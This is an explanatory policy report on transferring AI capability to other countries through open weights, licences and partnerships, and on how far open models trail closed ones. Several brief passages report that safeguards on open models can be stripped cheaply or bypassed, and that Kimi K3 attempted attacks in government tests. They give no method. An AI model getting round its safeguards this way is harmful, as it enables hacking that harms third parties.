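# Transferring frontier AI capability to allies through open weights and partnerships

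## What it means to transfer AI capability

Transferring AI capability means giving another country a new ability to use an advanced AI system, run one on its own machines, modify it, or build the next one. Transfer is an issue because a few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long pieces of work. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Governments and companies elsewhere can download a model that its developer has published, pay for access over the internet, license a copy, or form a joint venture with the owner. Each route gives the recipient something different, and knowing how a model is made helps explain the differences.

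### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the developer runs a vast amount of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure the text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. Compute refers to the specialised chips that do this work, along with the data centres and electricity they need.

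South Korea's A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, gives an idea of the scale. A consortium led by SK Telecom built it for a government programme. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that pretraining used about ten trillion tokens and between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over some 73 days. The leading developers have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, the H200's close predecessor, for all purposes in December 2025.

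Pretraining is followed by further training, usually called post-training. The Korean team trained its model on worked examples, merged several versions, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers. Recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarised the International AI Safety Report for 2026. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. Fine-tuning is a limited round that fits a model to a language, subject or task, while continued training updates all the weights on a larger scale to raise the model's general ability.

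The training run that produces a released model accounts for a minority of its developer's spending on research and development compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the share is a minority at all three companies. A country that receives a finished model avoids the cost of this earlier work, but it gets no record of what the developer tried and dropped.

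Inference means running a finished model to get answers. It doesn't change the weights, but every token uses compute, so its cost rises with the number of users and continues for as long as the model is used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. It also estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent about $2.7 billion on inference that year and $4.1 billion on training.

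A model's weights are a file, so copying them costs almost nothing. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, lets anyone download that file, usually without the training data or the full recipe. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers only the model's outputs. Some firms do both. Google, for example, sells access to its closed Gemini models and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Customers of a closed model can still transfer some of its capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this, and Denain and Wu cite the case as an example of how followers catch up cheaply.

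### Four levels of control

How much of this process a country can carry out for itself is a matter of degree, and four levels cover most cases.

- Using a model remotely. A teacher in Lisbon asks ChatGPT for a lesson plan, and the answer comes back from a machine that OpenAI or its cloud provider controls. Businesses do the same at volume through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which their software sends requests to the model.
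- Running a copy. A town hall installs a downloaded model on its own server and has it summarise planning applications. Nothing leaves the building, and the town hall needs chips and someone who can keep the system going.
- Adapting a model. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland had trained itself, to translate confidential documents. It now does that job better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), although Apertus is well below the frontier in general ability.
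- Building the successor. When the Korean consortium wants a better model than A.X K1, it can train one, since it has been through the whole process once.

Most countries are at several levels at once, and a higher level does not mean a better model. CNAS notes that all government-backed models trained from scratch outside the two leading countries lag far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A ministry may well use a homegrown model for its confidential files and an American one for everything else.

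### The withdrawal test

The four levels can feel much the same to users until the foreign supplier withdraws, so the test for any arrangement is what still works afterwards, and for how long. A supplier might withdraw because it goes bankrupt, because it changes its business, or because its government orders it to, as happened with foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey use the history of satellite navigation to explain why this test applies even between allies. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, after decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski also give the counter-argument that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad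 and have a strong commercial reason to stay. But a government order overrides that reason.

A country that only uses a model remotely loses it as soon as the supplier cuts off access. A copy on the country's own hardware keeps giving the same answers for as long as the chips work and the operators stay, and the supplier can't recall the file. But the country doesn't get the next version. If it can adapt its copy, it can keep fitting the model to new tasks, so the model takes longer to become obsolete. If it can build a successor, it can replace the model.

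It matters, though, which supplier has withdrawn. A copy that runs in a foreign company's cloud is as exposed as remote access, whoever holds the licence. A national data centre removes that exposure but still depends on chip suppliers. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS concludes that building such centres moves dependence from one layer of American technology to another. This dependence takes longer to have an effect, since installed chips keep working when deliveries stop. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, add that a model that passes the test at first may not pass it later, because a model under national control can acquire foreign dependencies through updates and connections to outside services.

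### Producers, allies and partners

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states and all other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states. The gap is usually measured by the two producers' share of the computing power for frontier AI, put at about nine-tenths. That figure goes back to Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters, which placed about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to track chips, and gives the United States 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, or roughly four-fifths together. The two estimates measure different things, and smuggling makes China's share hard to determine, but under either one the rest of the world has between a tenth and a fifth.

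Counting data centres by location also overstates how much the rest of the world controls. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The producers also depend on others, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). But no dependent state has comparable control over the finished models.

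An American ally, in the strict sense, is a country that has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, such as Japan, South Korea, Australia or the members of NATO. Treaty status has never fully determined what Washington offers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three tiers for access to chips and to the weights of the strongest closed models. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, allowed countries under an arms embargo almost no access, and capped the computing power that the large middle group, which included some treaty allies, could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with another general scheme.

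Gulf states can bargain with energy and capital, and they get large projects with conditions attached. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return, Woodward and Rogoyski write, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

China's partners more often receive a package. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, describes Chinese offers that bundle financing, computing infrastructure, cloud services and applications, whereas the United States has historically exported separate components. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM [large language model] infrastructure", which CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes as Chinese models together with hardware on the customer's premises. Another Chinese company, 01.AI, gave direct technical help with Kazakhstan's national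 model, which is reportedly built on an unpublished 01.AI base model. Mulani calls what both producers sell "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty". The groups can overlap, as in the Emirates, which host American data centres and also have a model project that uses Alibaba's Qwen.

### What "sovereign AI" means

Governments describe most of these projects as sovereign AI, a term with no agreed definition. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines it strictly, as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines it more loosely, as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which a country could achieve to some degree with a foreign model. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describes it as a spectrum of strategies that increase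 a country's capacity to make independent decisions, and explicitly not as self-sufficiency.

The number of initiatives depends on the definition. CNAS counts any government-backed initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and has material public money behind domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 it had found 184. More than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involve an American company. A definition that ruled out foreign partners would exclude most of the list.

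The term "sovereign AI" is vague partly because governments want different things from it. One wants to protect defence data, while another wants a chatbot that speaks its language properly. Marketing adds to the vagueness. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) documents how AI companies sell "sovereignty-as-a-service", sometimes in ways that hide a continuing reliance on American technology. The term is also easily confused with related ones. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cited in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), separates sovereign AI from data sovereignty (whose law governs the data) and cloud sovereignty (where the hosting is and who controls access to it).

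Singh and Sengupta go as far as writing the idea as a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and norms, meaning local languages and values (N), and take the weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights in the formula are policy priorities that add up to one. Control over models rises with direct spending on models and with the product of D and C, so data without chips, or chips without data, does not increase it. The formula captures the sense in which sovereignty is a matter of degree, but it fits the withdrawal test badly because a high score on one item can make up for a zero on another. A country with excellent data laws and no chips would have a respectable total but be unable to run any models.

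For questions of transfer, the most workable definition of sovereign AI is a government's effort to control the AI it depends on, at one or more of the layers of compute, models and data. This definition covers only the aim, and the four levels and the withdrawal test can be used to assess how far a given project achieves it.

### Good enough, or only the frontier

How much control a country needs is in dispute, and most policy advice starts from one of two positions. The first is that good open-weight models make dependence manageable, because most work does not need the best model in the world. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even in cyber defence, tasks such as sorting system logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first can be done without it. Better methods alone also halve the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability about every eight months. On this view,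 adopting AI too slowly is the greater danger. The Tony Blair Institute warns that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale risk losing competitiveness, and eventually some of their sovereignty, to those that do.

The opposing view is that only frontier access or ownership counts. Mulani expects the nations that control advanced AI to shape economic competitiveness and military capability for decades, and *AI Sovereignty* likewise argues that countries with more control have the strategic advantage. If power is relative, a model that was impressive last year is of little help against an opponent with this year's. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge but concede that, for security, "a trailing capability is a floor, not parity."

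Much of the disagreement comes from people having different tasks in mind. Translating a canton's documents has a fixed standard, and a model that meets it is no less useful because a better one exists elsewhere. Defending a network against an attacker who also has AI has no such standard, so the size of the lag between open and closed models matters a great deal. The second view has its own difficulty, because one of its two remedies, remote access to the frontier, fails the withdrawal test, and the other, owning a frontier model, is too expensive for nearly every country that might want one.

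The first view depends on someone continuing to publish strong models. At present the publishers are largely a handful of Chinese companies, whose government could restrict future releases. Washington could also limit which foreign open models American firms and allies may use, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on the download site.

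## What published weights give a country and what they leave out

Downloading a published model is the only way a country can get a copy of a powerful AI system without asking anyone's permission. The developer decides what the download includes. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model, was generous but still left much out.

### Inside the Kimi K3 release

Moonshot released K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. It is that small because Moonshot stores the weights at low precision. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained the model to work at that precision from the start of post-training.

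The weights come with configuration files and code for running the model, and free programs such as vLLM and SGLang can load it. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 16 of its 896 sub-networks and uses only about 104 billion weights. A 47-page technical report covers the design. A set of research notes titled *Kimi K3* lists six code repositories that Moonshot published under permissive licences. They include a library for handling the sub-networks in parallel and the platform of small virtual machines in which the model practised tasks during reinforcement learning. This code is of little use to a town hall, but a national laboratory that wanted to train its own model could learn a good deal from it.

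The training data is the largest omission. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that few developers share it or their code for pretraining and post-training. Without the data and code, nobody outside the company can repeat the training or check what the model learned from. This matters for a government that uses a Chinese model, because Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that such models carry some political discipline in their weights at release. A ministry that can't see the data has to find that discipline by testing.

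Developers also tend to keep the full recipe private, including the exact mixture and order of the data, the settings of each run and the experiments that failed. Technical reports only summarise it. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training, usually stay private too, although a builder could use one to restart from a point before post-training set the model's behaviour. Developers publish some of their internal evaluations. Moonshot's card gives scores on more than forty tests, including two of its own, under headings for reasoning, coding, agentic work and vision, but it has no heading for safety. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3's hacking ability in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a country that adopts the model has to do its own safety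 testing.

Apertus, the Swiss model, is near the other end of the range. Its developers, two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre, published the weights along with the scripts that rebuild the training data, the training code, the evaluation suite and the intermediate checkpoints. A team with enough chips could use these to repeat the training run. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reserves "fully open-source" for models released with code, training data and weights. A country can run and adapt a copy of either K3 or Apertus. From Apertus it can also learn how to build a successor, though Apertus is a much weaker model.

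### What a download makes permanent

Researchers can make their work repeatable by saving a copy of an open-weight model, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares how well Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's open-weight K-EXAONE imitate Korean survey respondents. It gives reproducibility as one reason for the comparison, since researchers can rerun the same open weights indefinitely, while a hosted commercial model can change over time. But the team used K-EXAONE through a hosted service, and only someone who has saved the weights can be sure of getting the same model next year.

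The permanence also helps attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone can use and modify released weights without oversight. In a November report published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two House committee chairs say that stripping the safeguards from a strong Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. They also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Published weights can therefore harm an ally even if it does not use them.

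An operator with a saved copy of the weights still has to maintain the model and the software that runs it. The sample instructions on Hugging Face for loading K3 with the Transformers library turn on an option that downloads and runs code from Moonshot's repository. A careful operator would save and inspect that code and then run only the saved version, but that version won't receive security fixes. Fixes for the programs that run the model come from outside developers, most of them abroad. If a certain phrasing reliably makes the model ignore its rules, for example, that flaw is in the weights and has no simple patch. The operator can filter the inputs or train the model further without Moonshot, or wait for Moonshot to release a new version.

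### Four licences compared

Models described as "open weight" come with very different licence terms. A developer can't use a licence to delete weights that a country has already downloaded, but a ministry or a national cloud company can hardly build a public service that breaches the licence.

Apertus uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use a work for any purpose as long as they keep the notices. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3, under another standard licence with one added sentence. That sentence required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to show the model's name prominently.

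The K3 licence, on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps that condition and adds a stricter one. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million in any twelve months. Internal use is exempt from both conditions.

Meta's 2025 Llama 4 licence withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union. The accompanying policy bans military use, though Meta has made exceptions for the American government and a list of allies.

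| Licence | Large users | Region | Military use | Ending the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Apertus) | No limit | No limit | No limit | No general power to revoke |
| Kimi K2 | Must show the model's name above the thresholds | No limit | No limit | No revocation clause |
| Kimi K3 | Must show the name; larger hosting businesses need an agreement | No limit | No limit | No revocation clause |
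| Llama 4 | Above 700 million monthly users, need Meta's permission | No rights for people and firms based in the EU | Banned, with exceptions | Meta may end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

On these terms, a European defence ministry would face fewer licence restrictions with a Chinese model than with Llama 4. The K3 licence does require users to obey "applicable laws and regulations", without specifying which country's, so anyone who uses the model in violation of a government ban also breaches the licence.

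The hosting clause is the one most likely to affect a national project. A ministry can run K3 for its own staff without paying or signing anything. A state telecoms company that rents K3 to hospitals and local councils would probably need a signed agreement with Moonshot, because almost any company of that size exceeds the threshold. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that Moonshot will take a share of its hosts' revenue.

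The clause may also affect prices. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allowed free reuse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that the price of using R1 could not rise far above the cost of renting the chips, because any host could undercut the others. K3 appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter with seven hosts, and Willison found that most of them charged the same price as Moonshot.

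Using the same model through an intermediary can bring further limits. The American data company Databricks forbids customers of its hosted Kimi models from using them or their output to train any competing AI system. The K3 licence allows derivative works and contains no such ban. A country that wants to train its own model on K3's answers therefore needs its own copy of K3.

### Who publishes strong models, and why

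Chinese companies dominate the supply of published weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in March that most of China's AI laboratories publish code and weights, and that Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face. Reuters (2026) reported that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead worldwide usage rankings.

Other suppliers include Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), about a fifth as many as K3. Google publishes Gemma, France's Mistral publishes many of its models, and South Korean companies have begun to release large ones. But the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. Governments rely on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts 40 national model projects that disclose how they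 were built. Of these, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another four combine that with training from scratch. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models only replaces one dependency with another.

A company can benefit from giving away an expensive model. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so it opened the later ones, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Publishing weights also helps a company get around a shortage of chips. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out, according to Interconnected, but other companies' data centres can serve the customers it can't, including some who would never send their data to a Chinese company. Webster adds that developers use the attention to win investment and talent, and that someone who builds on Qwen may later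 buy Alibaba's cloud services.

The Chinese state has its own reasons for backing open weights. The House committee chairs quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and describe state funds and subsidised compute that help developers sustain heavy losses. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment, with free weights drawing customers into a paid system around them. Webster sees a less deliberate policy, in which the government enjoys the goodwill and the challenge to expensive American services but hasn't settled how much openness it will accept. The commercial explanation better fits the timing of Moonshot's change of course. It also gives more cause for worry about future supply, because a company that publishes to get noticed has less reason to do so once it is famous. Alibaba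 has already tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which is no longer a discount price.

### What Beijing could withhold

In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks on foreign access to the country's best models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models within China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, cites a Reuters report that the restrictions could cover both open-weight and closed models.

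On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control catalogue. CSET describes the catalogue as a list of technologies banned from export and a longer list of those whose export is restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the proposed bans the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of publication.

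For other countries, the exemptions are the most important part of the draft. It covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through open releases and promises simplified licensing for new open-source exports. A country's existing copies would thus be unaffected, and Chinese companies could keep selling remote access, which fails the withdrawal test. The new control would apply to transfers of copies, which pass the test.

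It is unclear how strictly Beijing would apply the rules. Officials say most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and the ministry describes the revision as routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the revision as a possible change in China's long support for open models. Publication had not stopped by October, when Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while the draft was pending.

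Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to trigger a ban, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China, with or without a model. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in August, K3 was still far behind the best closed models at hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The October draft singles out that kind of ability.

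### What Washington can reach

American policy on chips and distillation affects the supply of Chinese models. An April report by the House Select Committee on China argues that China can't manufacture frontier chips in the quantity or quality it needs, and that it still obtains chips because of gaps in American policy and enforcement. Moonshot ran some of K3's tests on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tighter chip controls would slow the next generation of Chinese models, including those that allies could download. In the short run, though, a chip shortage encourages developers to publish their weights because they can't serve all their users themselves.

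The same month, the White House accused China of using distillation on an industrial scale to copy American models, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported distillation attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would set up a process for the government to deter the practice.

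The effect of blocking distillation on open models depends on how much of their ability comes from copying. The House committee chairs say that much of China's apparent progress comes from it, and that federal investigators found developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect other models' answers. Technical commentators instead attributed DeepSeek R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning and good engineering with limited chips. Moonshot likewise attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to a new architecture, which a company can't get from another model's answers. If both explanations are partly true, as seems likely, blocking distillation would somewhat weaken or delay Chinese open models but not end them.

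Governments have much less legal power over model weights once they are public. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) that developers lose control on release and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of a plain download, since it might count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected extends his argument, noting that a host that signs an agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese company, so Washington could block the deal under its rules on foreign technology transactions or put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Such agreements under the K3 licence create a chokepoint that K2 didn't have.

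Stopping American developers from publishing weights would also raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are protected speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections regardless.

In July and August, Nvidia and Microsoft both posted copies of an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open models protect customers from being locked into one provider and let them keep the value of what they build, but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The copy on Microsoft's site (2026) adds that the United States should be judged by its open ecosystem and not by one frontier model. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can't decide who leads once innovation spreads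 through open releases. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November after asking American companies why they use Chinese models. The companies cited price, flexibility and performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models.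 The chairs accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of data reaching China. They worry more about a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks years after the first official warning. They recommend building an American alternative, keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and agreeing rules with allies.

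### How far the hedge holds

Supporters of open weights describe them as insurance that no government can switch off. This is technically true of a file already on a country's own machines, and Beijing's draft would not try to disable one. The country's ability to use the file is less secure politically. If Washington bars Chinese models from sensitive American systems and then asks its allies to follow, as it did with Huawei, an ally's working copy may become unusable in the ministries that wanted it. DoorDash's six months gives a rough idea of how long it can take to replace a single model inside a larger system.

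Sceptics reply that the next generation of models can be withheld. The evidence since July shows that this could happen more than that it has happened. Moonshot has tightened its licence, Alibaba has held back its best model, and China has drafted a legal instrument for controlling model exports, but strong weights were still being released in late October. If releases stopped, cyber defence would suffer long before translation did.

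Open weights protect best against the loss of one supplier. A country that loses access to an American service can download Chinese models, and if Beijing restricts those, it can still rent from American companies. But both governments might restrict access at the same time, because both are worried about models being used for hacking. Washington's June order followed reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest model, and Beijing's draft names malicious code and vulnerability discovery. The models best suited to defending a country's networks are therefore the ones each government is most likely to withhold.

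## How far open models trail the closed frontier

A country that downloads an open-weight model gets roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier. Researchers measure this lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and ways of counting, so a lag figure is of little use unless the method is also given.

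### Measuring a lag

The lag at a given test score is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open one. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and it passed several scores that no earlier model had reached. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which passed several of the same scores, so the lag for those scores is 130 days, or about 4.3 months. To get an average, a researcher repeats this calculation at many scores, say every five percentage points, on as many tests as possible.

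The calculation assumes that somebody has run all the important models on every test, which is rarely true. If nobody tested the first open model that would have passed a given score, the calculation uses a later one that passed it and overstates the lag.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated lags using a combined score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so an average over release days alone will be lower than an average over all days.

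### General ability

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. For October 2025, it measured how much later the best open models reached each score than the best closed models, using scores since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch rounded it to three months in its headline. On an average day, open models were about seven points behind, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

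The second measurement covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Epoch counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test results. The average lag was four months and the average gap 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026 and counted as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November, because the error ranges of the two scores overlap heavily. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

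Epoch describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The evidence that the gap grew is weak, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different counting methods, and the 2026 figure of four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval.

Individual releases vary more than these averages. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was 175. Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model, and it trails the best Chinese one by about three months. An ally that agreed to avoid Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind the frontier instead of about three.

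Extrapolating these trends has worked badly so far. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. In *Prediction* (2026), he did not take the result very seriously, because the same exercise on 18 separate benchmarks gave an almost flat line at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

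No single set of tests works well across several years either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark is tied to the period when it was written. Once the leading models all score close to 100 per cent on an old test, it can't distinguish between them, and open models appear to have caught up.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

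CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task solves it half the time. Once the abilities are on one scale, CAISI can see when American models first reached the ability of a given Chinese one. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than twelve times as high.

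The results on individual tests explain how DeepSeek and CAISI could reach such different answers about one model.

| Test | Who can see the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
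| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outside parties | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro is level or a few points behind on the public tests, but more than thirty points behind GPT-5.5 on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it could not have chosen tests because the Chinese model did badly on them.

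A wider comparison, covering about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks (nine public and eight private), showed the same pattern. In 2026, open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew.

The most likely explanation is that public test questions and answers are on the internet, and developers who don't filter them out carefully train their models on them. Developers can also keep adjusting a model to raise its score on a well-known test, which improves the score more than the underlying ability. Closed laboratories do this too, but Epoch AI suspects that open developers do it more aggressively, and warns that its own estimates of the gap may be too low for this reason. Closed laboratories may also have an advantage that no test measures,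 because they have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

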